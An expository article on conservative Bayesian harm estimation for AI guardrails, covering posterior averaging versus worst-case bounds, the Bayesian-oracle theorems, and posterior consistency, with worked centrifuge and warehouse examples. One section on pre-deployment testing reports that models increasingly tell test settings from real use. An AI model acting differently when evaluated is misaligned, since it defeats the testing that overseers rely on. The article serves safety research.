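# Conservative risk estimation when the true world model is unknown

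## World models, posteriors and the probability of harm

Conservative risk estimation is a way of judging whether an action is dangerous when nobody knows which description of the world is correct. An AI system may have many candidate descriptions, each assigning a different probability that the action will cause harm. A conservative estimate takes the highest probability from any description that is still plausible, rather than the average, and treats it as an upper bound on the true probability. Researchers in AI safety developed the idea, drawing on Bayesian statistics, and economists use similar ideas to study decisions under unknown odds.

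An AI agent proposes an action whose true probability of causing harm depends on how the world works, which the data reveal only in part. The aim is to compute, from the data alone, a number that the true harm probability will not exceed, or will exceed only with a small, stated chance. The central work on this question is *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025). They explain the problem by imagining a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The highest harm probability given by any member is at least as high as the true one, because the right member's figure is among those compared, whereas a majority vote can fail if the right member is in the minority. In practice some theories fit the data better than others, so the calculation has to take their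 plausibility into account, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

A system that could compute such a bound could check every proposed action at run time and refuse the risky ones. Researchers call this check a guardrail.

### Why a clean test is not a guarantee

Developers usually look for danger by giving a system prompts or tasks before they release it and counting the harmful responses. In the 2024 blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that such tests are spot checks, which can show that something is wrong but may fail to detect a dangerous system.

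Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and sees no harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that the harm rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the probability that 520 independent prompts all produce no harm is 0.999^520, or about 59 percent. Reducing that probability below 5 percent takes almost 3,000 prompts, or almost 30,000 if the harm is ten times rarer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a shortcut for the same calculation in drug trials. If no adverse event occurs among n patients, the upper 95 percent limit on its probability is about 3/n.

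All of this assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Kaur shows that without some such assumption, a test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on harm in deployment, because harm might occur only on inputs that the test almost never samples but real users almost always send.

Testers can get a real guarantee if they can ensure that test inputs resemble those in deployment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that updates, after every test, an upper bound on the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure not yet seen. The tester can stop as soon as the bound is low enough without invalidating the statistical guarantee. The basic result requires independent test inputs from the same distribution as deployment, and an extension covers known differences between the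 two distributions. However, the guarantee is about a rate over a whole population of inputs, which may be very low even when the one action under consideration is dangerous.

A system that behaves differently under test undermines even that. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did a year earlier. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The benchmark does not measure whether models act on the difference, but a tester who cannot rule that out cannot rely on a clean result.

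Estimating each action's risk in context, at the moment of decision, avoids the need for test conditions to match deployment. It instead assumes that the candidate world models include a correct one.

### Hypotheses and Bayes' rule

A *hypothesis*, which some papers call a "theory", is one candidate world model. It assigns probabilities to harm and to everything the system might observe. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all hypotheses the system can consider, and the *true hypothesis*, written τ*, is the one that generates the data. Before any data arrive, each hypothesis τ has a *prior weight* P(τ), and these weights add up to one.

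The main theorems assume *realizability*, which means that the true hypothesis is in the class and has a prior weight above zero. This is easier to satisfy with a very large class. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, suggest a class of world models that computer programs can approximate, which they consider large enough to make the assumption innocuous. With a class this large, however, nobody can carry out the resulting calculations exactly.

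The *likelihood* P(D | τ) is the probability that hypothesis τ gives to the data D that the system has in fact observed. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior weight to give the *posterior* probability of the hypothesis:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / (sum of the same product over all hypotheses in the class)

Suppose a laboratory centrifuge has a rotor that may be sound, worn or cracked. These three hypotheses have prior weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. On a slow test run, the machine vibrates with probability 0.1 if the rotor is sound, 0.3 if it is worn and 0.5 if it is cracked. A technician makes four slow runs, and the machine vibrates only on the third.

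The likelihood for the sound rotor is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729. The same calculation gives 0.1029 for the worn rotor and 0.0625 for the cracked one. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.0437, 0.0309 and 0.0063, which add up to 0.0809. Dividing each product by this total gives posteriors of about 0.54, 0.38 and 0.08. The single vibration raises the probability of wear, while the three smooth runs lower the probability of a crack.

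These posteriors become the prior weights for the next observation. If a fifth run vibrates, the probability of a crack rises to about 0.19.

### Harm as a yes-or-no variable

The theory represents harm by a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Given a context x, which includes the proposed action, each hypothesis τ assigns a probability P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) to harm. The theory allows any definition of harm that gives a yes-or-no answer. Developers do not have to write down a rule that identifies harm, but they do need some process that puts information about it into the data. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that process to future work. The hypotheses can also represent uncertainty about what "harm" means, since two of them may agree on every physical event but disagree on whether a certain outcome is harmful.

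The simplest case is a decision process that moves from one state to the next. The system is in state s, takes action a and arrives in a next state s'. If harm depends only on where the system ends up, then a hypothesis about how states follow one another is enough to give a harm probability:

P(H = 1 | s, a, τ) = sum over all s' of P(s' | s, a, τ) × P(H = 1 | s')

The first factor differs between hypotheses. In this simple case the second is the same for all of them.

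In the centrifuge example, the current state is a stationary machine and the proposed action is to run it at full speed. There are three possible next states: the machine runs normally, which harms nobody; it makes an emergency stop, which injures someone with probability 0.02; or the rotor bursts, which injures someone with probability 0.9. If the rotor is worn, an emergency stop has probability 0.10 and a burst 0.02, so the probability of harm is 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.020. The table gives this probability for all three hypotheses, with their posteriors after four slow runs.

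| Rotor | Posterior | Emergency stop | Burst | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.54 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Worn | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Cracked | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.364 |

The true harm probability is one of the three numbers in the last column, and the largest is more than 300 times the smallest. Four slow runs have made the crack unlikely, but they are far too few to justify dismissing it.

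The same formula works whether or not the data record harm. If the next state includes an injury report, P(H = 1 | s') is 1 or 0, and past injuries help identify the right hypothesis. If nobody records injuries, the probability must come from another source, such as a language model's judgement of the outcome, which may be unreliable.

### Independent records and running logs

How much a posterior can guarantee depends on how the data were generated. Observations are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., if each comes from the same unchanging distribution and none affects another. The technician's four runs are i.i.d. if the speed is always the same and the runs do not change the rotor. The likelihood is then a product with one factor per run, so the order of the runs does not matter.

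Now suppose an automatic controller runs the tests, raising the speed after every smooth run and lowering it after a vibration. The chance of vibration on the fourth run depends on the results of the first three, so the data are *sequential*. The likelihood is still a product, but each factor is the probability of an observation given all the observations before it.

The same contrast appears in decision processes. If an operator runs a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) many times, random draws from the pooled records give i.i.d. data. The log of an agent that learns as it acts is sequential, because each observation changes the agent's next action and therefore what it observes next. A guardrail also changes what is observed, since nobody sees what a blocked action would have led to.

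Machine learning research often ignores this difference. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) observe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that it is common to train a system first and deploy it afterwards, even when its outputs will change the inputs it later receives. Their learner, which imitates a demonstrator, has no separate training and deployment phases and works in environments that respond to its actions. Bengio and colleagues adapted one of the paper's theorems for their bound on sequential data.

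If the data are i.i.d., realizability holds, and no two hypotheses in the class are the same distribution, the posterior eventually converges to the true hypothesis. With sequential data, the posterior may not converge to the true hypothesis, and in general we can only say that the true hypothesis's posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight. This weaker result is still enough to bound the probability of harm, and it is more useful because AI agents usually produce sequential data.

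### Where the idea came from

Cohen and Hutter observed that designers cannot program an agent to avoid every bad outcome in a complex environment because they cannot list them all. Their 2020 agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95 percent. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. This pessimism discourages novelty, unlike an earlier agent by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter that assumed the best case to encourage exploration. The pessimistic agent can also defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe.

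In February 2024, Bengio proposed a related design in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Its hypotheses could be computer programs, and a program's prior weight would halve with each additional bit needed to write it down. The AI would reject an action if any hypothesis still plausible given the data predicted major harm. The post outlined a research programme whose theorems had yet to be worked out.

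Some of them followed within months in the Bayesian oracle paper, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. While pessimism determines the 2020 agent's whole plan, the guardrail in this paper only screens actions proposed by another agent, which can be of any kind.

The two lines of work have since diverged. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) expanded the Scientist AI into a full proposal for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, kept the mentor but dropped the minimum over world models. Their agent is cautious because it allows for a very large loss that never occurs in the true environment. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, state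 their safety result relative to the posterior instead of the unknown true distribution. They write that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. The 2025 harm bounds do address that question, but they assume that the true hypothesis is in the class.

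## Averaging over hypotheses or taking the worst plausible one

In the committee that Bengio and colleagues imagine, suppose nine of ten members put the probability of harm at 1 percent and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 50 percent. Averaging their figures with equal weights gives 5.9 percent, which is far too low because the nine wrong members outweigh the correct one. Taking the highest figure gives 50 percent, which is correct here but would be fifty times too high if the other nine were right.

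Both the average and the highest estimate are calculated correctly, and the dispute is over which one a guardrail should use. The average is a fair price for a bet on harm when nobody knows which hypothesis is right, and the highest estimate is an upper bound on the true probability.

### Two estimates from one posterior

Real hypotheses are weighted by their posteriors instead of equally. Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse proposes to store two poorly labelled chemicals in the same room, and harm means that someone is injured. Three hypotheses remain: the chemicals are inert together (posterior 0.6, harm probability 0.01), they give off an irritant gas (posterior 0.3, harm probability 0.02), or they are explosive (posterior 0.1, harm probability 0.5).

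The *posterior average* weights each hypothesis's harm probability by its posterior:

P(H = 1 | x, D) = sum over all τ of P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

In the warehouse example, this is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.062. The explosive hypothesis has a tenth of the posterior probability but accounts for about four-fifths of the total.

The *cautious bound* is the highest harm probability in a *plausible set* S, which contains the hypotheses probable enough to take seriously:

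cautious bound = maximum over τ in S of P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

If S includes the explosive hypothesis, the bound is 0.5. If not, it is 0.02. The table compares each estimate with the truth.

| True hypothesis | True harm probability | Average (0.062) | Bound with explosive in S (0.5) | Bound without it (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 0.01 | 6 times too high | 50 times too high | 2 times too high |
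| Irritant | 0.02 | 3 times too high | 25 times too high | exact |
| Explosive | 0.5 | 8 times too low | exact | 25 times too low |

The last column shows that taking the maximum is not always cautious. When the maximum leaves out the explosive hypothesis, the bound is only a third of the average. The average avoids this problem because every hypothesis contributes to it.

Either method is usually safer than relying on the single most probable hypothesis, which here gives 0.01. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system that ignores competing explanations can be both wrong and overconfident.

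### Which hypotheses count as plausible

Researchers have proposed three rules for choosing the hypothesis or hypotheses that set the bound.

The rule that Bengio and colleagues use for i.i.d. data has no parameter to set. It multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by its harm probability, selects the hypothesis with the largest product and reports that hypothesis's harm probability. The three products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.05, so the rule selects the explosive hypothesis and reports 0.5. The rule uses the products only to select a hypothesis, not as estimates of harm. A hypothesis with fifty times the harm probability of another has the larger product unless the other is at least fifty times as probable.

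Their main result for sequential data uses a *plausibility threshold*, α. The system ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. In the warehouse example, the ratios are 0.6/0.6 = 1 for inert, 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 for irritant and 0.1/1.0 = 0.1 for explosive. Any α up to 0.1 keeps all three hypotheses and gives a bound of 0.5, while an α of 0.2 removes the explosive hypothesis and lowers the bound to 0.02.

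Cohen and colleagues had used the same test to decide which models of a human demonstrator their imitation learner should consider. The test differs from a simple cut-off when the posterior is spread over many hypotheses. If a thousand hypotheses each have a posterior of 0.001, a cut-off at 0.01 keeps none of them, whereas the ratio test with α = 0.01 keeps a hundred. The most probable hypothesis always passes the ratio test, so the set of kept hypotheses is never empty.

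The third rule comes from Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which adds hypotheses from most to least probable until they cover more than a fixed share β of the posterior. The rule works for harm as well as for reward. With β = 0.95, the inert and irritant hypotheses cover only 0.9, so the rule adds the explosive one too and the bound is 0.5. With β = 0.8, the first two are enough and the bound is 0.02.

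The rules' estimates diverge as evidence against the explosive hypothesis accumulates. In the next table, its posterior falls while the inert hypothesis stays twice as probable as the irritant one. When the inert and irritant hypotheses tie for the largest product, the table lists the higher of their two harm probabilities.

| Posterior of explosive | Average | Largest product | Threshold, α = 0.001 | Share, β = 0.95 |
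|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.0005 | 0.014 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The share rule drops the explosive hypothesis first, because it excludes whatever lies in the last 5 percent of the posterior, however dangerous. The threshold rule keeps it longest only because α is so low in this example, and a low α causes needless refusals. The average declines smoothly, but under all three rules the maximum jumps from 0.5 to 0.02 at some point, so two nearly identical datasets can lead to opposite decisions.

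### The case for averaging

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 30 percent of the events they give a 30 percent probability happen. The posterior average is calibrated if the truth is a random draw from the prior. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the documentation for the statistical software Stan, gives a short argument that starts by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and simulating data from it. By Bayes' rule, among all the simulations that produce a particular dataset, the fraction in which a given hypothesis is the true one equals its posterior probability. *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (2007) proves the matching result for predictions and stresses that this calibration averages over both the data and the parameters drawn from the prior.

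Suppose we simulate warehouses in this way until 10,000 of them have produced exactly the records that the agent has seen. The chemicals will be inert in about 6,000 of these, produce an irritant in 3,000 and be explosive in 1,000. If the agent stores the chemicals together in every warehouse, it will cause injuries in about 60 of the inert cases, 60 of the irritant cases and 500 of the explosive cases. The total is 620 warehouses, or 6.2 percent, which matches the average. The cautious bound of 0.5 overstates this rate about eightfold.

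Using the average also leads to a lower total loss across this collection. Suppose the loss is one unit for refusing, which requires a second room, and ten for an injury. Storing the chemicals together everywhere leads to a total loss of 6,200 units, while refusing everywhere leads to a loss of 10,000. An agent that uses the average stores them together. An agent that uses the bound refuses because it expects storing them together to lose five units per warehouse, and it loses 3,800 more units in total as a result.

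Averaging can still be cautious. If an injury counts as a loss of 100 units, accepting has an expected loss of 62,000, and averaging also leads to a refusal. A defender of averaging can therefore argue that the severity of harm belongs in the loss, so there is no need to exaggerate its probability. Grünwald (2023), in *The E-Posterior*, states the general principle that if the prior truly describes the decision maker's beliefs, choosing the action with the lowest posterior expected loss is optimal for any loss function.

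Another argument for averaging does not start from anyone's beliefs. The blog post *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)* summarises the complete class theorem. One decision rule dominates another if it is never worse in any state of the world and is better in at least one. Under weak conditions, the rules that no other rule dominates are exactly those that minimise a posterior expected loss. A worst-case rule is therefore either dominated or equivalent to averaging with some other prior, perhaps one that puts more weight on dangerous hypotheses. However, the theorem does not identify the right prior, so it cannot show that the explosive hypothesis should have a probability of 0.1 rather than 0.4.

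The bound also discards information. An action with a harm probability of 0.5 under all three hypotheses has the same cautious bound as storing the chemicals together, but it would cause injuries in about 5,000 of the 10,000 warehouses instead of 620.

### One actual world

The agent has only one real warehouse. The 10,000 in the calculation are hypothetical, and thousands of them are harmless. If the chemicals in the real warehouse are explosive, the probability of an injury is 0.5, and good average performance across the hypothetical warehouses does not protect the people who work in the real one.

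*Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) notes that the calibration result also requires the prior to match the process that generates the data. Nobody knows of such a process for world models, and there is only one world to observe. A system's confidence in its own calibration doesn't help much either, because Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that any coherent Bayesian, one whose probabilities are consistent with each other, expects to be well calibrated. The system would be just as confident if its prior made explosions a hundred times less likely.

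Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) distinguish two standards in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*. A method has *Bayesian validity* if it rarely misleads on average over truths drawn from the prior, and *frequentist validity* if it rarely misleads whatever the truth is. If the model of the data is correct, frequentist validity implies Bayesian validity under every prior, but a method that has Bayesian validity under one prior can lack it under another. In their simulations, standard Bayesian estimates were overconfident for some ways of generating the true parameters, while estimates adjusted for frequentist validity remained reliable.

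The cautious bound aims to meet the frequentist standard. In the theorem for sequential data, the true hypothesis is fixed, and the probability that it ever generates data on which the bound fails is at most δ. This probability averages over the data that the actual world might produce, not over other possible worlds. The prior still matters, because α must be lower if the prior gives the true hypothesis less weight, and a lower α admits more hypotheses and can raise the bound.

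Grünwald makes a similar exchange with a different formula. One way to build his *e-posterior* is to divide each hypothesis's posterior by its prior weight. If the three warehouse hypotheses began with equal weights, the results are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Multiplying them by the harm probabilities gives 0.018, 0.018 and 0.15. The average is 0.062 again, but Grünwald takes the largest, 0.15. This is below the third hypothesis's harm probability of 0.5, so the bound can be lower than the true risk for some datasets. His definitions do imply that, whichever hypothesis is true, the ratio of the true risk to the bound averages at most one over the data that hypothesis could generate. He writes that such bounds "get loose rather than wrong" if the prior is poor.

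Developers who average over hypotheses can block the warehouse plan by lowering the *refusal threshold*, C, the estimated harm probability above which the guardrail refuses an action. The plan's average harm probability is 0.062, so C = 0.05 is low enough. But this threshold also blocks an action whose harm probability is 0.062 under every hypothesis, while the cautious bound with C = 0.1 would allow that action and still block the warehouse plan. The two actions have the same average, so no threshold on the average can separate them. Averaging treats disagreement about the odds, which economists call ambiguity, in the same way as known odds. That is appropriate for someone who fully trusts the prior, but anyone who doesn't has reason to be more cautious when the hypotheses disagree.

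### Rare and irreversible harm

If harm is frequent and people can recover from it, an agent that uses the average soon corrects its mistakes. Suppose it stores the chemicals together and someone suffers a minor injury. Bayes' rule raises the posterior of the explosive hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.81, and the average jumps from 0.062 to 0.41, most of the way to 0.5. The information may be worth a slight injury, but the correction comes too late if the accident destroys the warehouse and kills the people inside.

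An agent cannot always solve this problem by learning. Cohen and Hutter point out that general environments may contain traps, which are mistakes an agent can never undo. So no algorithm can guarantee a limit on how much reward an agent will lose while learning in such environments.

The difficulty is worse when the harm is rare, because the data may contain no examples of it. One of Cohen and Hutter's proofs uses an extreme case, pairing the true environment with a twin that is identical until a certain event happens and gives only zero rewards afterward. Until the event happens, both make the same predictions about everything the agent sees, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their prior weights, however much data the agent collects.

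In such a case, the average depends on the hypotheses' relative prior weights, which no observation can correct. Suppose the true hypothesis has almost all of the posterior and gives an action no chance of causing harm, while its twin makes harm certain. If the twin has a hundredth of the truth's prior weight, it adds about 0.01 to the harm estimate. If it has a ten-thousandth, it adds about 0.0001. The cautious bound is 1 in both cases if the plausible set includes the twin. This bound protects against a catastrophe nobody has seen before, but if the twin is false, the guardrail may block a harmless action indefinitely. Bengio lists keeping such overestimates moderate as an open problem.

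The most recent designs differ in approach. The 2026 plan for a disinterested predictor by Bengio and colleagues estimates risk with the system's approximation to the posterior average and applies caution through the threshold for blocking an output. Its guardrail blocks an output if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by at least a set amount. If the risk is 0.01 when the output is withheld, a posterior average of 0.062 for releasing it raises the log-odds by 1.9, and a cautious bound of 0.5 raises them by 4.6. With a limit of 3, the guardrail would release the output if it used the average and block it if it used the bound. Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries, and suggest that safety-critical uses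 may need additional caution, such as wide confidence intervals.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, suggests that this guardrail could test the highest of a set of harm estimates. It could then proceed, refuse or defer the decision. If the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, the warehouse agent could defer until someone had checked the labels.

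## The bound for independent, identically distributed data

For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues prove that the largest-product rule, which selects the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, eventually gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one. They use a classical theorem to show that the true hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior, then derive the bound from this in two lines of algebra.

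### Why the posterior finds the truth

Their Proposition 3.1 has three conditions besides i.i.d. data. First, the hypothesis class must be *countable*, which means that its members can be listed, even if the list is endless. Every finite class is countable, and so is the set of all computer programs, because each program is a finite string of symbols. The set of all real numbers between 0 and 1 is not countable. Second, the hypotheses must all be different distributions over observations. Third, the prior must give the true hypothesis τ* positive weight, a condition called realizability.

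Under these conditions, two things happen with probability one:

(a) The posterior of τ* converges to 1, and the posterior of every other hypothesis converges to 0.

(b) There is a number N such that, after N or more observations, τ* always has a higher posterior than any other hypothesis.

Part (b) follows from part (a). By (a), the posterior probability of τ* stays above one half from some point on, so no other candidate can equal it after that point.

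The second condition restricts the data as well as the class. Suppose an operator never runs a centrifuge at full speed, and two hypotheses differ only in what they predict at full speed. Both then give the same distribution over everything the operator records, so the proposition does not cover a class that contains both.

Part (a) comes from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 with only an outline of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof. It starts by assuming that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior and then generates the data. The posterior of any hypothesis is then a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In the earlier centrifuge example, a crack had a posterior of 0.077 after four slow runs. Vibration on the fifth run would raise this to 0.186, and no vibration would lower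 it to 0.049. The hypotheses together give these outcomes probabilities of 0.21 and 0.79, so the expected posterior is again 0.077.

A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability one. Here its limit is the probability of the hypothesis given the whole infinite sequence of data. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of each event in that sequence equals its true probability, and since no two hypotheses are the same distribution, only one matches all the frequencies. The limit is therefore 1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for the others. Most of Miller's proof shows that the function from infinite data to the true hypothesis is regular enough for probability theory to handle.

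The law of large numbers applies here because every observation comes from the same distribution. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example where the observations are independent but come from different distributions, and the analogue of Doob's theorem fails.

Doob's theorem allows exceptions, which are true hypotheses for which the posterior may not converge, as long as their total prior weight is zero. Bengio and colleagues need a countable class to rule out this possibility for τ*. If τ* has a positive prior weight, it cannot belong to a set whose total weight is zero, so it is not an exception, and we don't need to assume that it was drawn from the prior. This argument fails for a continuum, such as all possible biases of a coin, because a smooth prior gives each bias a probability of zero, so any one of them could be an exception.

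### From the posterior to a bound on harm

Lemma 3.2 is more general than the harm bound. Let f(τ, D) be any quantity that is never negative and never exceeds some fixed limit, and let τ̃ be a hypothesis with the largest product P(τ | D) × f(τ, D). A largest product always exists, because the posteriors add up to one and so only finitely many products can exceed any given positive number. The lemma states that after N or more observations,

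f(τ*, D) ≤ f(τ̃, D)

The proof is a chain of two inequalities:

P(τ* | D) × f(τ̃, D) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) × f(τ̃, D) ≥ P(τ* | D) × f(τ*, D)

The first inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior, by part (b), and f is nonnegative. The second holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing both ends by P(τ* | D), which is positive, gives the lemma.

For Proposition 3.3, the harm bound, let f be the harm probability that each hypothesis gives in context x. After N or more observations,

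P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)

A rival with a lower posterior than the true hypothesis can have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only if its harm probability is higher. Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.5 and a harm probability of 0.1. The rule will select a rival with a posterior of 0.3 only if its harm probability is at least 0.167, which is higher than the true 0.1.

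The bound can fail if the true model does not yet have the highest posterior. If the true model has a posterior of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.1, the product of the two is 0.01. Another model with a posterior of 0.8 and a harm probability of 0.02 has a product of 0.016. The rule therefore selects the other model, and the resulting risk estimate of 0.02 is a fifth of the true risk.

### A sample size that nobody knows

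The same N works for every context because it comes from Proposition 3.1, which concerns only the posterior and does not involve x or harm. Once the number of observations passes N, the inequality holds for every action, even if an adversary chooses the actions. A guardrail can therefore check a million actions without the chance of an error accumulating as it would over a million separate statistical tests.

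However, the theorem does not give the value of N, which depends on the true hypothesis and on the data that arrive. An observer can see which hypothesis has the highest posterior but not whether another will overtake it later, so nobody can tell from the data alone whether the bound already holds.

More computing power does not solve this problem. Bengio points out that it can bring a learned estimate closer to the exact posterior without new data, but Proposition 3.3 already assumes the exact posterior and still requires N observations.

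### How fast the evidence builds up

Although N is unknown, we can calculate how quickly the truth gains on any particular rival. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how strongly an average observation favours the true hypothesis over a rival τ:

KL(τ* ‖ τ) = sum over all observations z of P(z | τ*) × log [P(z | τ*) / P(z | τ)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. On a slow run, the centrifuge vibrates with probability 0.1 if the rotor is sound and 0.5 if it is cracked. If the rotor is sound, the divergence from the cracked rotor's distribution is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37 nats per run. A worn rotor vibrates with probability 0.3, and the divergence from its distribution is only 0.12 nats per run, so ruling out wear takes about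 three times as many runs as ruling out a crack, for the same starting odds.

By Bayes' rule, each new observation z adds log [P(z | τ*) / P(z | τ)] to the logarithm of the posterior ratio P(τ* | D) / P(τ | D). For i.i.d. data these additions are independent, and their mean is the KL divergence. After n observations, the expected log ratio is therefore

log [P(τ*) / P(τ)] + n × KL(τ* ‖ τ)

Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^-20, about one in a million, and a single rival has nearly all the rest. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of program length, this happens if the true program is 20 bits longer than its rival. The log ratio starts at −20 × log 2, or −13.9 nats. At 0.05 nats per observation, the true hypothesis becomes as probable as its rival after about 277 observations on average. Another 92 make it 99 times as probable. Each extra bit of length adds about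 14 observations, so a true program 1,000 bits longer than its rival would need about 14,000 to become as probable.

These figures are averages, and real data fluctuate around them. For example, if each observation is a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.5 and the rival model assigns it a probability of 0.346, the divergence is 0.05 nats. After 277 observations, the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 5 nats, and the true model is still behind about half the time. For a 97.5 percent chance that it is ahead, we need about 580 observations.

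In his 2024 post on a cautious scientist AI, Bengio expected the set of plausible hypotheses to shrink exponentially, in general, as data accumulate. For any one rival, the KL divergence gives the exponent. An infinite class may contain rivals with divergences arbitrarily close to zero, in which case no single rate covers them all. Bengio and colleagues note that a rate would follow from the central limit theorem if the variances of the additions had a common finite upper limit. Proposition 3.1 does not need this assumption and gives no rate.

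Evidence about rare dangers accumulates especially slowly, because the divergence is an average over all observations. Suppose two hypotheses agree about everything except a situation that arises once in a million observations, where the true hypothesis gives harm a probability of 0.5 and the rival gives it 0.01. Each time the situation arises, the evidence for the true hypothesis grows by 1.6 nats on average, but that is only 0.0000016 nats per observation. If the true hypothesis again starts at 2^-20, its posterior probability takes about 8.6 million observations to match the rival's. By then the situation will have arisen about nine times and caused harm about four times, so the guarantee comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

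### Classes that cannot be listed

Many statistical models have continuous parameters, so their hypothesis classes are uncountable. A posterior is *consistent* at a given truth if it concentrates in ever smaller neighbourhoods of that truth as data accumulate.

Doob's theorem still applies, but we may learn little from it about a particular truth. In an extreme case that Miller discusses, the prior puts all its weight on one point, so the theorem holds but the posterior is wrong for every other truth. Miller replies that a sensible prior makes such exceptions rare. If the model has finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume. But Miller accepts that we cannot use the theorem to tell whether any given truth is an exception, and that with infinitely many parameters the exceptions can form a very large set.

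Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that if each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, the posterior is consistent whenever the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. This condition is not sufficient when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For any wrong distribution, Freedman could construct a prior that meets the condition but whose posterior converges to that distribution with probability one. A finite sample shows only some of the outcomes, so conclusions about the rest depend on the prior. The posterior can be inconsistent if the prior has what Freedman calls "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails".

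Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe one such prior. The data come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, but the posterior for the parameter concentrates on 3/4. They add that the posterior is inconsistent for most pairs of a prior and a true distribution, in a topological sense of "most".

Some Bayesians replied that nobody would use such priors. Diaconis and Freedman answered with an example based on a prior that a statistician had proposed for practical use. The task is to estimate a fixed quantity from measurements whose errors follow an unknown symmetric distribution. For some error distributions, the Bayesian estimate ends up near one of two wrong values, one on each side of the truth, each with probability about one half. The mean or median of the measurements would converge to the right answer.

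Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, reports a mistake of this kind found while reviewing another researcher's work. The analyst starts with a guess at the distribution and estimates from the data how much weight to give it. Under the model, some values should repeat exactly, which continuous measurements never do, so the absence of repeats counts as evidence for giving the guess more weight. Depending on the prior for this weight, the posterior may converge to the truth, a blend of the truth and the guess, or the guess alone.

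*On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) gives two conditions that together guarantee consistency at a particular truth. The prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses within any KL divergence of the truth, however small. There must also be a statistical test that separates the truth from all hypotheses outside its neighbourhood, with error rates that fall to zero uniformly. The posterior probability outside the neighbourhood then falls exponentially. These conditions are not necessary, and *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) gives an example in which the posterior is consistent although the condition on the prior fails.

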